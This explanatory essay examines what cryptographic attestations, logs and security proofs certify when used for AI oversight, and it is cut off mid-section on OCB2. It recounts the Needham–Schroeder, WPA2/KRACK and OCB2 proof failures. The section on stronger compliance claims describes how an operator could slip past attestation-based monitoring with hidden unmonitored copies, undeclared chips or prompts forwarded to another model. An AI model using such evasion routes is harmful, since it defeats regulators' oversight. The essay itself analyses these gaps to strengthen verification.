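# When cryptographic attestations for AI oversight certify less than they claim

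## What an attestation, a log entry and a security proof each state

An attestation is a signed statement about the state of a machine or the software it runs, made so that someone elsewhere can check it. The technique comes from ordinary computer security, where a bank's server might use it to decide whether to deal with another machine. Developers, cloud providers and researchers now propose using attestations, along with tamper-evident logs and mathematical proofs, as evidence that AI systems comply with rules. A regulator or treaty inspector could then check a company's claim while the company keeps its model and its users' conversations private.

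An attestation, a log entry and a security proof each support a narrow conclusion, while a compliance statement usually needs a broad one. The gap is easy to miss because the cryptography itself can be sound. Similarly, some security protocols failed after researchers had proved them secure, because the proofs covered less than their readers supposed.

### Hashes, signatures and commitments

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash or digest. NIST's *FIPS 180-4*, the US government standard for the common hash functions, treats a hash function as secure when nobody can feasibly find a message that produces a given digest, or two different messages that share one. A short string can therefore stand in for a model file of hundreds of gigabytes. Changing one number in the file almost certainly changes the hash.

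A signer creates a digital signature with a private key, which they keep secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* lists three uses for signatures: to detect changes to the data, to authenticate the signer, and to show a third party that this signer really did sign. None of these establishes that the signed statement is true, so a false statement can have a valid signature.

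A commitment is a published value that fixes hidden data so that the owner cannot change it later. In the simplest version, the owner hashes the data together with a long random number and publishes only the hash. When the owner later reveals the data and the number, anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. The commitment fixes only what was hashed. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, warns that a careless scheme for hashing model weights, such as one that doesn't specify the order of the numbers, could give two very different models the same hash without anyone breaking the hash function.

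### Remote attestation, step by step

Bursell's *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* uses an example to explain the purpose of attestation. Suppose you ask someone you do not trust to run your program in a protected part of their computer, and they tell you that they have. Because you do not trust them, their answer does not help you. The confirmation has to come from something other than the operator, and in remote attestation it comes from the chip.

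The protected part is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a chip that isolates a program from the machine's operator and can produce attestations about the program. Early versions protected a single application. Newer ones from AMD and Intel protect a whole virtual machine (a software-made computer with its own operating system), which makes them more practical for AI work.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, provides the usual names for the parties. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, issued it as RFC 9334. The *attester* is the machine that produces evidence, which is signed data about itself. The *verifier* checks that evidence against expected values. The *relying party*, perhaps a user or a regulator, acts on the verifier's result. The *endorser*, normally the manufacturer, vouches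 that the machine can produce trustworthy evidence.

At the factory, the maker ensures that the chip holds a secret key and signs a certificate for the matching public key. This certificate is called the endorsement. When the machine starts, code in read-only memory hashes the next piece of software before handing control to it. That piece then hashes the one after it, and so on up to the operating system and sometimes the application. These hashes are called the measurements. No earlier layer measures the first one, so the verifier has to trust the endorser about that layer.

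Later, a verifier sends the machine a nonce, an unpredictable number used only once. The chip signs the measurements together with the nonce and sends them back. The verifier checks that the maker certified the key, that the key produced the signature, that the nonce is the one it sent, and that the measurements match the reference values, which are the hashes it expects. If the results satisfy its policy, the verifier signs a result for the relying party, which applies its own policy.

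Somebody also has to act on the verifier's result. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the industry body that writes specifications for security chips, points out that a verifier has no effect on security if it only stores attestations that nobody reads.

Birkholz and colleagues allow one organisation to hold several roles, which may well be the normal arrangement in AI. A company that writes the software can also publish the reference values and even run the verifier. A match then shows that the machine loaded what the company published. The company cannot load a different build on that machine and still pass, but the match doesn't show an outsider whether the published build was any good.

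### Log entries and zero-knowledge proofs

An append-only log ties its entries together with hashes so that outsiders can detect whether an entry was later altered or removed. An entry shows that someone submitted an item and that the log still holds it unchanged. The item may have been false from the start, and other items may never have been logged. Gloria Z imagines a data centre that logs a declaration of the time, server, model, input and output for each piece of work, with hashes in place of the raw data. An inspector would still have to establish that the declarations are accurate, that the work they describe follows the rules, and that they cover all the work. The log stops the company from revising its declarations once the inspector starts asking questions. For published software, the Trusted Computing Group notes that a log makes it hard for an operator to deploy a malicious build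 and hide it afterwards, but does not guarantee that anyone inspected the build.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation on committed data gave a stated result, without revealing the data. A typical statement would be "the model behind commitment *c*, given this input, produces this output". Such a proof is worth having because it is sound, which means that nobody can prove a false statement except with negligible probability. But it covers only what the prover committed to, so showing that commitment *c* holds the model the public actually uses requires separate evidence. Proving model outputs is also slow, by several orders of magnitude according to Gloria Z, which is a large part of why so many proposals use hardware instead.

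### What a security proof covers

Attestation schemes, logs and encrypted connections all use protocols, which are fixed exchanges of messages between parties. Formal analysis uses mathematics or machine checking to examine whether a model of a protocol has a stated property. The analyst writes down the protocol model, the property and a threat model, which lists what an adversary can and cannot do. A successful proof establishes that the property holds in the protocol model against that adversary.

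**Symbolic analysis** treats messages as algebraic terms and assumes perfect cryptography. The adversary controls the network and can read, block, alter and invent messages, but can open an encrypted message only with the right key. Blanchet (2022), in *The Security Protocol Verifier ProVerif and its Horn Clause Resolution Algorithm*, shows how one of the two most widely used tools works; the other is Tamarin. If senc(*m*, *k*) stands for message *m* encrypted under key *k*, a single rule defines decryption:

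sdec(senc(*m*, *k*), *k*) → *m*

ProVerif then reasons about what the adversary may come to know. Writing att(*x*) for "the adversary may know *x*", the decryption rule becomes

att(senc(*m*, *k*)) ∧ att(*k*) ⇒ att(*m*)

The steps of the protocol become rules of the same form. To prove that a value *s* stays secret, ProVerif shows that no chain of rules leads to att(*s*). *AutoTam* (2026) states the general idea that the property must hold whatever order the parties act in and however the adversary interferes. To prove authentication, ProVerif similarly shows that if Alice finishes a run that appears to be with Bob, then Bob started one that appeared to be with Alice.

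ProVerif may run forever without reaching an answer. It also sometimes finds a "false attack" that the protocol does not allow, because its rules let a step repeat without limit even where the real participant performs it once. This simplification errs towards false alarms rather than false proofs.

**Computational analysis** stays closer to real machines. Messages are strings of bits, and the adversary is any algorithm with limited running time and some probability of success. Barbosa, Barthe and colleagues, in *SoK*, a survey of computer-aided cryptography, give the usual definition: a scheme is (*t*, *ε*)-secure if every adversary that runs for time at most *t* breaks it with probability at most *ε*. The proof is normally a reduction. Barthe, Grégoire and Zanella-Béguelin (2012), in *Computer-Aided Cryptographic Proofs*, describe its form: for any adversary that breaks the scheme, there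 exists another that breaks an underlying assumption, such as the hardness of some mathematical problem. In outline,

chance of breaking the scheme ≤ chance of solving the hard problem + a small error

so if the problem is hard, the scheme is secure. Analysts often get there by changing the adversary's task a little at a time, and bounding the effect of each change, until they reach a version whose odds they can calculate.

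A symbolic proof does not in general carry over to the more realistic computational model, so tools such as the one in *CryptoVerif* (2023) work in that model directly. For example, an adversary who learns half the bits of a key has a much easier job in the computational model, but a basic symbolic model cannot represent this partial leak because it treats the key as a single indivisible symbol.

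The computational proof also depends on an assumption, that a particular problem is hard to solve. If someone solves it, the reduction is still a correct theorem, but it no longer shows that the scheme is secure. Events in 2026 have made such assumptions harder to take for granted. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an AI-found attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, though the attack affects no production system. In December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, and the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

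Formal analysis is still useful. Tamarin helped researchers find a flaw in an early draft of TLS 1.3, the protocol behind secure web connections, before anyone had to depend on it. But Barbosa and colleagues caution that machine-checked proofs are "only as good as the statements being proven", and that attacks often turn up outside the simplified core that the analyst modelled. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptography blog post, says that in mathematics too, a computer can check a proof, but human experts are often needed to judge whether the theorem is the right one.

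*Understanding the Usability of Cryptographic Verification Tools* (Islam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 16 users of Tamarin, ProVerif and similar tools, 13 of whom rated their own expertise as advanced or deep. Ten were confident or very confident that their models matched the real protocol, and three were only slightly confident. Half said their confidence was limited by the lack of a systematic way to validate a model against the protocol, and seven had no way to cross-check the model against the actual code. Only three worried about whether the standard adversary was realistic. The sample is small and self-selected, so it is weak statistical evidence. But these are experienced users, and their main doubt is whether the model matches the protocol, which no prover checks.

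### One valid report and five stronger sentences

If every check on a report passes, the verifier can conclude that *a chip whose key the maker certified loaded software with hash h*. A compliance statement might include any of five stronger claims based on this, but each needs evidence that the report does not contain.

**"The software is safe."** Malicious software also has a hash, so to conclude from *h* that the software is safe, an auditor must first know which source code produced it. The cleanest way to establish this is a reproducible build, in which anyone can compile the published source and get exactly *h*. A signed record from a trusted build service is a common substitute. Someone competent must then review the source, and the measurement must cover everything that affects the program's behaviour. Gloria Z thinks gaps in this coverage are perhaps the most likely failure of all,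 because a start-up option outside the measurement can change what the program does without changing *h*.

**"It is still running."** The measurement describes what the machine loaded, and an intruder who later takes over the operating system may alter the program without disturbing it. The nonce gives less help than one might expect. It provides freshness, the assurance that the chip produced this evidence for this request, but the measurement inside may be old. Birkholz and colleagues estimate its age as a sum:

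(time of check − time the nonce went out) + (time of signing − time of measurement)

The verifier can time the answer to its nonce with its own clock, but it has to trust the attester about when the measurement was taken. A machine that booted thirty days ago can answer a new nonce in two seconds with a thirty-day-old measurement. Better evidence would include repeated reports, measurements that continue after launch, and a stripped-down system with no tools for changing software while it runs. Even then, the state can change right after the chip signs, so the verifier can only decide how much delay to accept.

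**"It is the only copy."** The report has no information about this. The operator can start a second virtual machine beside the first, with a different model and no monitoring, and the isolation that protects each machine also prevents it from detecting the other. Gloria Z calculates that in a data centre of 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, a hidden 1% would together perform 10^17 operations a second. They would reach 10^24 operations, a limit in one proposed AI treaty, in roughly 100 days. To rule this out, an inspector would need an inventory of the chips and an account of what each was doing, perhaps with the help of power readings, network traffic and surprise challenges that only a chip with the declared model in memory could answer in time. Gloria Z counts ruling out hidden chips among the problems that have no settled design.

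**"It handles my request."** A genuine report from one machine does not help a user whose messages go to another. The user also needs a binding, a cryptographic tie between the report and the user's connection that makes the check fail if anyone swaps either one. In one common approach, the TEE creates a key for the encrypted connection and includes it in the data that the chip signs, so that only the attested program can read what the user sends. This covers only the first machine that receives the request. A request to an AI service may pass through several servers and on to graphics processors, and each of these needs its own evidence. In one of Gloria Z's examples, a chatbot runs in a properly attested environment but forwards every prompt to an outside company's model, which the report does not cover.

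**"The rules are met."** Regulators want this statement, but the evidence needed to support it depends on what the rule demands. If every prompt must pass through a safety filter, a review of the source behind *h* can show that the program calls the filter. If the filter must also catch dangerous requests, someone has to test it, because reading the code won't settle that. A rule about everything a company does brings back the problem of the hidden copy. Bursell remarks that people use "attestation" quite loosely, and RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* applies the word to assurances about an AI model's performance, fairness and robustness in the same short guide that describes TEEs. A reader could easily mistake a hardware signature for one of those assurances.

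The same three questions help in assessing any scheme of this kind: what the evidence binds together, who must be trusted, and how an outsider can check the claim. In the plain report above, the chip's signature binds *h* and the nonce to a key, and the maker's certificate binds that key to a genuine chip. A verifier must trust the people behind the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, software and keys that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. These people include the chip's designers, the factory staff who handled its key and the programmers who wrote the code that takes the first measurement. Anyone with the maker's public certificate can verify the signature in a fraction of a second, but hardly anyone outside the manufacturer can inspect the chip.

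## The Needham–Schroeder protocol, analysed in 1989 and broken in 1995

The Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol, which dates from 1978, lets two computers confirm each other's identity over an untrusted network. It has only three essential messages. In 1989 three researchers, including Needham, analysed it with a formal logic, found one weakness, and otherwise derived roughly the guarantees its users wanted. In 1995 a three-page note showed that one user could still impersonate another. Whether that counts as a failure of the protocol is still open to argument.

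### The three messages

Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, wanted authentication to work without a central machine in charge of the network. Each user has a public key, with which anyone can encrypt a message to them, and a secret key that decrypts it. Each also invents a nonce for the session: *Na* for Alice, who starts, and *Nb* for Bob, who responds. The full protocol has seven steps, but four of them only fetch public keys from a server. The other three are:

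1. Alice → Bob: {*Na*, Alice}, encrypted for Bob
2. Bob → Alice: {*Na*, *Nb*}, encrypted for Alice
3. Alice → Bob: {*Nb*}, encrypted for Bob

After message 1, Bob knows only that someone calling themselves Alice wants to talk. When *Na* comes back in message 2, Alice concludes that Bob is there, because only he could have decrypted it. Bob likewise concludes that he is talking to Alice when *Nb* comes back in message 3, since only she could have decrypted that number. Because both numbers are new, neither party can be receiving replayed messages from an old session.

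Needham and Schroeder also suggest numbering later blocks of data from one of the nonces, so that an intruder who doesn't know the starting number cannot insert a forged block. This works only if the nonces stay secret.

Needham and Schroeder end their paper by warning that such protocols are prone to "extremely subtle errors" that normal use is unlikely to reveal, and by asking for techniques to verify the protocols.

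### What the 1989 analysis derived

Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1989), in *A Logic of Authentication*, supplied such a technique, now usually called BAN logic after their initials. It tracks what each party is entitled to believe as the messages arrive. The analyst first *idealises* the protocol by replacing each message with the statement it is supposed to convey. The analyst then writes down the initial assumptions and applies fixed rules to them. Two of the rules matter most here:

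- If P believes that *Y* is a secret shared only with Q, and P receives a statement *X* accompanied by *Y*, then P believes that Q once said *X*.
- If P also believes that *X* is fresh, then P believes that Q believes *X* now.

The actual message 3 contains only one number, *Nb*. Its idealised form is the statement "*Na* is a secret shared by Alice and Bob, and Bob believes that *Nb* is one too", with *Nb* attached as proof of origin. Bob assumes from the start that *Nb* is a secret between himself and Alice, so by the first rule he concludes that Alice made the statement. He knows that *Nb* is new, so by the second rule he concludes that she believes the statement now. Bob ends the run believing that Alice believes she shares the secret *Na* with him. Similar steps from message 2 lead Alice to believe that Bob believes *Nb* is a secret between them.

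The logic could find real problems, so a reader in 1990 had some reason to trust it. Each party could reach these conclusions only by assuming that the public key delivered by the server was current. Burrows and colleagues called this a weakness, since an intruder could replay an old delivery containing a compromised key. They also traced a similar weakness in another protocol from the 1978 paper to an assumption that, they say, Needham and Schroeder had not realised they were making.

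### The attack and the one-name correction

*An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (Lowe, 1995) describes an intruder who controls the network, as in the 1978 threat model, but is also a registered user with whom others may willingly start a session. If Alice opens an ordinary session with this intruder, Charlie, he can use it to complete a session with Bob in her name.

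The weak point is message 2, which does not identify its sender. Alice expects a reply from Charlie and cannot tell that the one she receives came from Bob, so she helps Charlie answer Bob's challenge. Nobody breaks any encryption, and Alice and Bob both follow the protocol. Lowe points out that if Bob is a bank that accepts the two nonces as proof of the sender's identity, Charlie could order a transfer from Alice's account to his own.

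The correction adds one name to message 2:

Bob → Alice: {Bob, *Na*, *Nb*}, encrypted for Alice

Alice now sees Bob's name where she expected Charlie's, and stops. Lowe presents this fix as an instance of the rule that a message should name somebody if its meaning depends on who they are, which Abadi and Needham published in 1994.

The note only conjectured that the corrected protocol was safe. In 1996 Lowe, in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, went further with a model checker, a program that explores every sequence of events that a small model allows. The model had one Alice, one Bob and an intruder who could intercept, replay and invent messages, and could decrypt anything encrypted with his own key. FDR, the model checker, tested two requirements:

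- Alice commits to a session with Bob only if Bob has taken part in a run with her.
- Bob commits to a session with Alice only if Alice has taken part in a run with him.

The original protocol met the first requirement. FDR found a sequence of events that violated the second, and this was the attack from the 1995 note. The protocol had gone unbroken for seventeen years, and such tests typically took less than two minutes.

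FDR found no attack on the corrected version, but the model covered only one session between two honest users. Lowe therefore proved by hand that any attack on a larger system, with more users and overlapping sessions, would imply an attack on the small one.

### Why the earlier analysis missed it

The 1989 analysis covers what trustworthy parties come to believe, so Charlie was outside its scope. On their second page, Burrows and colleagues say they allow for hostile intruders but do not try to deal with "the authentication of an untrustworthy principal" (a principal is a user or machine taking part) or with the unauthorised release of secrets.

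This exclusion affects the initial assumptions, where a reader might not look for it. The analysis assumes that the nonces are secret rather than deriving their secrecy, and the attack makes that assumption false. Bob starts by believing that only he and Alice know *Nb*, but in the attack Charlie learns it too.

The idealised messages also contain more than the real ones. Idealised message 2 includes the statement that *Nb* is a secret shared by Alice *and Bob*, so it already contains the name that Lowe had to add to the real message. In effect, the analysis was of a slightly better protocol than the one specified. An analyst idealising the corrected version would probably have written much the same statement, and the two versions would then have been indistinguishable in the logic.

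Burrows and colleagues give a test for idealisation. Roughly, a message may stand for a statement if its recipient can deduce that the sender must have believed that statement. Message 3 passes when all users are honest but fails once Charlie is on the network, because Bob can then receive *Nb* even though Alice never believed that she shared anything with him.

Lowe calls the 1989 proof incorrect. That seems right if the proof was meant to cover a network with dishonest users, but its deductions do follow from its assumptions. The problem is in the translation of messages into statements, which the analyst does by hand before applying any rules.

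### Which guarantee failed

In *A Hierarchy of Authentication Specifications* (1997), Lowe distinguished four of the meanings "authentication" can have. These distinctions are still in use, and the *Property Specification* chapter of the Tamarin Prover manual points users to ready-made templates for them. The table applies the four levels to Bob when he finishes a run that appears to be with Alice.

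| Level | What must be true | In the original protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Aliveness | Alice has been running the protocol | Holds |
| Weak agreement | Alice has been running it, apparently with Bob | Fails |
| Non-injective agreement | As above, with Alice as the initiator and both holding the same values for chosen data, such as *Na* and *Nb* | Fails |
| Injective agreement | As above, and each of Bob's runs matches a different run of Alice's | Fails |

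Bob gets aliveness because only Alice could have decrypted message 2. But she thought she was talking to Charlie, so weak agreement fails, and so do the two stronger levels. Alice and Bob end up holding the same two numbers, but Bob thinks he shares them with Alice, while Alice thinks she shares them with Charlie.

Alice is better off than Bob. FDR confirmed that when she finishes a run with Bob, he has been running the protocol with her, so she has at least weak agreement. Saying that the protocol "provides mutual authentication" leaves out this difference.

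A secrecy property also fails. As Khan, Mukund and Suresh state it in *Generic verification of security protocols*, when Bob responds to someone he believes to be Alice, only he and Alice should know the secret he generates. They add that the flaw's seriousness depends on what people use the protocol for. If Bob only wants to know whether Alice's computer is switched on, the flaw does him no harm. If he derives an encryption key from the two nonces, Charlie can derive it too. The numbering scheme that Needham and Schroeder suggested would also lose its protection, since Charlie would know the starting number.

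### Broken, or used outside its assumptions?

Needham did not accept that the protocol was broken. Paulson recalls in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* that Needham and other senior security researchers were "jolly annoyed". Needham objected that the intruder in the 1978 paper controls the network but is not one of its users, and that the paper offers its services to "principals that choose to communicate securely", which Charlie does not. Dolev and Yao introduced the stronger intruder, who is also a registered user, in 1983. The attack is impossible for the weaker 1978 intruder, so Paulson considers the protocol correct by its own design criteria. He adds that the 1978 paper stated its assumptions but almost nobody seems to have noticed.

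The objection has force, but it makes the 1978 text sound clearer than it is. Needham and Schroeder never say outright that every registered user is honest. They explain that the server must name Bob when it sends his public key, in case Alice receives the key of "some miscreant" instead. They also want to prevent one "shoddy" authentication server from upsetting the clients of the others. So they did expect some bad behaviour from parties with keys. These passages don't settle the matter, though, because the miscreant they describe gets between Alice and Bob, whereas in Lowe's attack Alice chooses to contact the attacker.

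A stronger reply to Needham is that Alice and Bob both chose to communicate securely, and Bob is still deceived. Bob is safe only if Alice and everyone she contacts are honest, and he has no way to find out who those contacts are.

Admitting only honest people would not be enough either. The model in *The Inductive Approach to Verifying Cryptographic Protocols* (Paulson, 2001) includes a spy whom the other users accept as an honest agent and who also holds the keys of some compromised users. The reasoning is that if a spy gets one person's key, communications between other people should not suffer. By that standard, the original protocol fails as soon as one key leaks, even if every admitted user is honest.

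Part of the difficulty is that neither the 1978 paper nor Lowe's 1995 note states the protocol's overall goal, although both discuss authentication at length, as Yatapanage and Jones (2024) observe in *Using Rely/Guarantee to Pinpoint Assumptions underlying Security Protocols*. The two tests from 1996 do state one. Yatapanage and Jones consider two candidates. The first is that only the two parties know both nonces after a successful run. This fails in practice even for the corrected protocol, because a dishonest partner can always pass a secret on. The second is that each party has confirmed the other's identity, which needs strong assumptions and a definition of "confirmed".

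One of the hidden assumptions that Yatapanage and Jones list misleads Alice. She sends someone her nonce, gets it back with a new one, and concludes that the same person created the new one. In Lowe's attack, she sent her nonce to Charlie, but Bob created the new one.

So the protocol is broken for a network that strangers can join, but Needham's defence holds for a closed group whose members are all honest and never lose a key. The "large networks" in the 1978 title are hard to imagine as such a group.

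### What the word "proved" could tell a user

If a bank in 1990 had heard only that researchers had proved the protocol correct, it could not have known whether the proof allowed for dishonest customers. It also could not have known that the proof assumed the nonces were secret, or that Bob's assurance about Alice was weaker than hers about him.

Burrows and colleagues were open about the first two points. They present the logic as a way of asking what a protocol achieves and on which assumptions, and they list the initial beliefs. But the bank would have needed to read the report itself and realise that "an untrustworthy principal" might be a third party whom one of its customers contacted. The report does not mention the difference between Alice's assurance and Bob's.

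The bank would also have had to consider how it used the protocol. *Environmental Requirements for Authentication Protocols* (Canetti, Meadows and Syverson, 2002) demonstrates attacks on published protocols that are infeasible when the protocol runs alone, even many times over, but feasible when it runs alongside certain applications. A proof about the protocol in isolation does not rule out these attacks.

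A careful user can learn more from the proof of the corrected protocol, because Lowe ends by stating its assumptions. The proof assumes that secret keys stay secret and that an intruder can neither guess a key nor alter an encrypted message before replaying it. The last assumption can fail under cipher block chaining, a method of encrypting long messages piece by piece, because an intruder may be able to split the encrypted message into smaller valid ones. Lowe says the proof is not valid in that case.

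Other researchers have since proved the corrected protocol secure by different methods. Thayer Fábrega, Herzog and Guttman detailed the conditions under which it achieves authentication. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) proved the protocol secure against active attacks without assuming perfect encryption, provided it is built from standard cryptographic components that themselves have security proofs. A bank relying on this result would still have to check that its software uses such components.

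## Three later proofs that missed a flaw: WPA2, OCB2 and anonymous attestation

A security proof can miss a flaw because its model omits part of the real system, because a step in the deduction is wrong, or because the definition of "secure" is too weak to exclude a broken scheme. The Wi-Fi standard WPA2 suffered mainly from an incomplete model, and the encryption method OCB2 from a faulty deduction. The problems with direct anonymous attestation, which lets a security chip attest without revealing which chip it is, began with weak definitions. Standards bodies had adopted all three before anyone noticed the flaws.

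### What the 2005 Wi-Fi proof covered

WPA2 protects the radio link between a client, such as a laptop, and an access point, such as a home router. The two already share a master key, which in a home network comes from the Wi-Fi password. When the client connects, they run the *four-way handshake*, which confirms that both hold the master key and gives them a new session key:

1. Access point → client: nonce *A*
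2. Client → access point: nonce *C*, with an integrity code
3. Access point → client: the group key, encrypted, with an integrity code
4. Client → access point: confirmation, with an integrity code

Both sides compute the session key with a key derivation function, KDF:

session key = KDF(master key, *A*, *C*)

An eavesdropper sees both nonces but cannot compute the session key without the master key. The integrity codes depend on the session key, so an outsider cannot forge messages 2 to 4. The access point uses the group key for messages it broadcasts to all its clients.

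In *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS*, He, Sundararajan and colleagues (2005) set out to prove the correctness of 802.11i, the technical standard behind WPA2. They used Protocol Composition Logic, which lets an analyst prove things about each part of a protocol and then combine the results. The project's web page, Stanford Security Lab's *Protocol Composition Logic (PCL)*, lists authentication and secrecy as proved for 802.11i.

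Readers had good reason to take the result seriously. The same research programme had already found serious vulnerabilities in 802.11i, and the standards body had adopted its fixes. He and colleagues also wrote in their abstract that the proof holds for "a variety of failure recovery strategies", which readers could easily have taken to include the routine loss of a message.

### The step after the handshake

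After a client derives the session key, it *installs* the key, which means it starts encrypting packets with it. The client numbers these packets, and the cipher uses both the key and the packet number. If the client encrypts two different packets with the same key and number, an attacker may be able to decrypt them.

Installing a key resets the packet number to its starting value. Radio links lose messages, so an access point that receives no confirmation sends message 3 again. A client that had already installed the key would then install it again, and its packet numbers would start over under a key already in use.

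In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker within radio range could cause this deliberately, without knowing the password. They called it a key reinstallation attack, or KRACK. The flaw was in the standard itself, so some variant of the attack affected every WPA2 implementation (Vanhoef and Piessens, *Release the Kraken*, 2018). Attackers could decrypt and replay traffic, and with two of the three permitted encryption methods they could also forge it. The attack was worse on some devices, such as those running Android 6, which replaced the session key with zeros when message 3 arrived again.

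Except on devices with that extra bug, the attacker never learns the session key, and nobody impersonates anybody in the handshake. So KRACK does not contradict the two properties that He and colleagues claimed. The encryption also had a security proof of its own. Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs*, a blog post from the week of the announcement, explains how two proofs could leave room for the attack. In outline, they established:

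- Handshake: an attacker does not learn the session key.
- Encryption: if an attacker does not know the key, *and no packet number repeats under it*, the traffic is confidential.

Nobody had proved the condition in italics. It depends on when the client installs the key, which is part of neither the message exchange nor the cipher.

### Did the proof remain true?

Galois, a company that sells formal verification, defends the original proofs in *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*. It argues that the discovery does not invalidate them because they never covered the behaviour that KRACK exploits. In its view, a proof rules out a certain class of problem in a well-defined area, which helps the next researcher decide where else to look. Galois does blame researchers for habitually writing "we have proved this protocol secure" in their abstracts for fear that the actual theorem will sound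 dull.

Backes and Schunter (2006), in *From Absence of Certain Vulnerabilities towards Security Proofs*, similarly defend an earlier proof about a protocol for software that visits several online shops and collects signed offers. A researcher had verified with a proof assistant that no shop could alter previous offers unnoticed. Others then found an easy attack that always works, in which a dishonest shop gets honest ones to sign new offers in a parallel run. The model had no rule giving the adversary this ability. Backes and Schunter fault the model, not the proof, because the model covers only the abilities somebody thought to list.

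The defence of the Wi-Fi proof is right about the main point, but two later findings weaken it. Galois also says that, as far as anyone knew, the models behind the proofs matched the specification. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2*, disagree. They list three simplifications in the 2005 analysis, any one of which would have hidden the original KRACK attacks:

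- It did not explicitly consider the properties of the encryption that uses the session key.
- It left out every counter except the one for the group key, and assumed that this one only ever increases. Devices that follow the standard can violate that assumption.
- It modelled each handshake as a straight line from first message to last, without the loops in the standard that let a client return to an earlier step.

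A model may leave things out, but here it also assumed something that the standard did not guarantee.

The deduction also had a problem, which was public ten years before KRACK. Cremers (2007), in *On the Protocol Composition Logic PCL*, pointed out that the basic logic's only rule for concluding that another party had taken part in a run required a digital signature. The four-way handshake instead uses integrity codes made with a shared key. Changhua He and colleagues had extended the logic to cover hash functions, but Cremers showed that the extension was unsound, meaning that it could lead from true premises to a false conclusion. The Stanford group later published a version of the logic with a new semantics, but the worked example was a simple challenge and response rather than the Wi-Fi handshake.

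The 2005 proof relied on an unsound rule, so it did not establish its conclusion. Cremers and colleagues later proved authentication for the patched handshake by another method, so the conclusion was probably still true of the simplified protocol. Repairing the 2005 proof would not have revealed KRACK, so the main fault was in the model.

In 2005, a reader could have checked whether any step of the model represented installing a key, and whether message 3 could arrive twice. This meant comparing the model with the standard, which was difficult. Cryptography Engineering criticizes IEEE, the body responsible, for keeping its standards behind a paywall for the first six months and describing the handshake in scattered pseudocode. A reader without the standard could still have asked whether anyone had proved the encryption proof's condition that packet numbers never repeat.

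### The fixes, and a proof that included installation

IEEE's first fix barred devices from resetting the packet number when they reinstall a key already in use. Vanhoef and Piessens reported in 2018 that the fix was inadequate for the group key. A device compared the new key only with the one currently installed, so it could accept an old key again if another had been installed in between. The access point can deliver a group key in a handshake or when a client wakes from a power-saving mode, and IEEE had not accounted for how the two interact.

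Some vendors' patches had problems too. Apple's patch stopped the original attack, but macOS reused its old nonce when it renewed the session key. Half of the 18 devices that Vanhoef and Piessens tested accepted replayed broadcast messages, and the researchers suspected that faulty hardware was usually the cause. They told the news site of PortSwigger, a web security company, that the new results were less serious than the original ones and that replayed broadcasts have little impact in practice.

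Vanhoef and Piessens proposed a better defence for the group key and argued for it informally, but left formal analysis out of scope. They concluded that preventing key reinstallation was harder than expected and called for formal models of the standard.

Cremers and colleagues built such a model in Tamarin. It covers the four-way handshake, the separate handshake for renewing group keys, the power-saving mode and the encryption of packets, with any number of devices and sessions. The model would have missed KRACK again if it had made the usual assumption of perfect encryption, so they added a rule that an attacker who obtains two different messages encrypted with the same key and packet number learns the key. Real attackers gain less than this from such a pair, but a proof that holds against the stronger attacker also holds against the weaker one.

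With the fixes removed, the model exhibited the KRACK attacks. This is a useful test of a model, because it shows that the tool could have found the known problem. With two countermeasures in place, Cremers and colleagues proved that the keys stay secret and that the handshake achieves injective agreement, the strongest of Lowe's four levels of authentication. The countermeasures were:

- A client does not reset the packet number of a key that is currently installed.
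- A client deletes its group key before entering the power-saving mode.

The proof took about 70 intermediate results. Tamarin found nearly all of them automatically in around two hours, and spent most of that time showing that packet numbers do not repeat, the condition that earlier analyses had neglected.

This proof has limits too, which Cremers and colleagues state clearly. They neither found a way to make a client reinstall a group key, the subject of the 2018 bypass, nor proved that it is impossible. The analysis also excludes mistakes in individual products. No proof about the standard could have ruled out Kr00k, a flaw in which some Wi-Fi chips kept transmitting after a client had disconnected.

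*Modelling of 802.11 4-Way handshake attacks and analysis of security properties* asks whether attacks like KRACK violate a required property or show that the list of required properties is too short. The 2005 proof's list was too short. It included key secrecy and authentication, which were reasonable requirements for a handshake, but left out the privacy of traffic, which users wanted.

WPA3, the successor to WPA2, has a new password-based handshake called SAE. In *What a Mesh*, Metere, Lilli and colleagues (2026) modelled it both as an exchange of messages and as the sequence of states inside a single device. The version they analysed already included fixes for earlier attacks. They found over 20 previously undocumented issues in the standard, not all of which lead to practical attacks. Some were deadlocks, where a device gets stuck, which ProVerif is unsuited to finding. IEEE has accepted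 most of their patches.

SAE was adopted partly to stop attackers from recording a connection and then testing password guesses offline. The symbolic model assumes that such guessing is impossible, so proofs in that model cannot be evidence that SAE prevents it.

### OCB2: a theorem used outside its conditions

OCB2 encrypts a message and protects it against tampering in a single pass. It is a *mode of operation*, a method for processing messages of any length with a block cipher such as AES, which handles only 16 bytes at a time. Phillip Rogaway published it with a security proof in 2004, and ISO included it in its authenticated encryption standard, ISO/IEC 19772, in 2009.

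The computational proof covers both forgery and secrecy, assuming that the underlying block cipher is good. OCB2 must encrypt the same block differently at different positions, so it combines each block *M* with a mask Δ that depends on the position. It does this in two ways, where E is the block cipher under the secret key and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit:

- XE: E(*M* ⊕ Δ)
- XEX: E(*M* ⊕ Δ) ⊕ Δ

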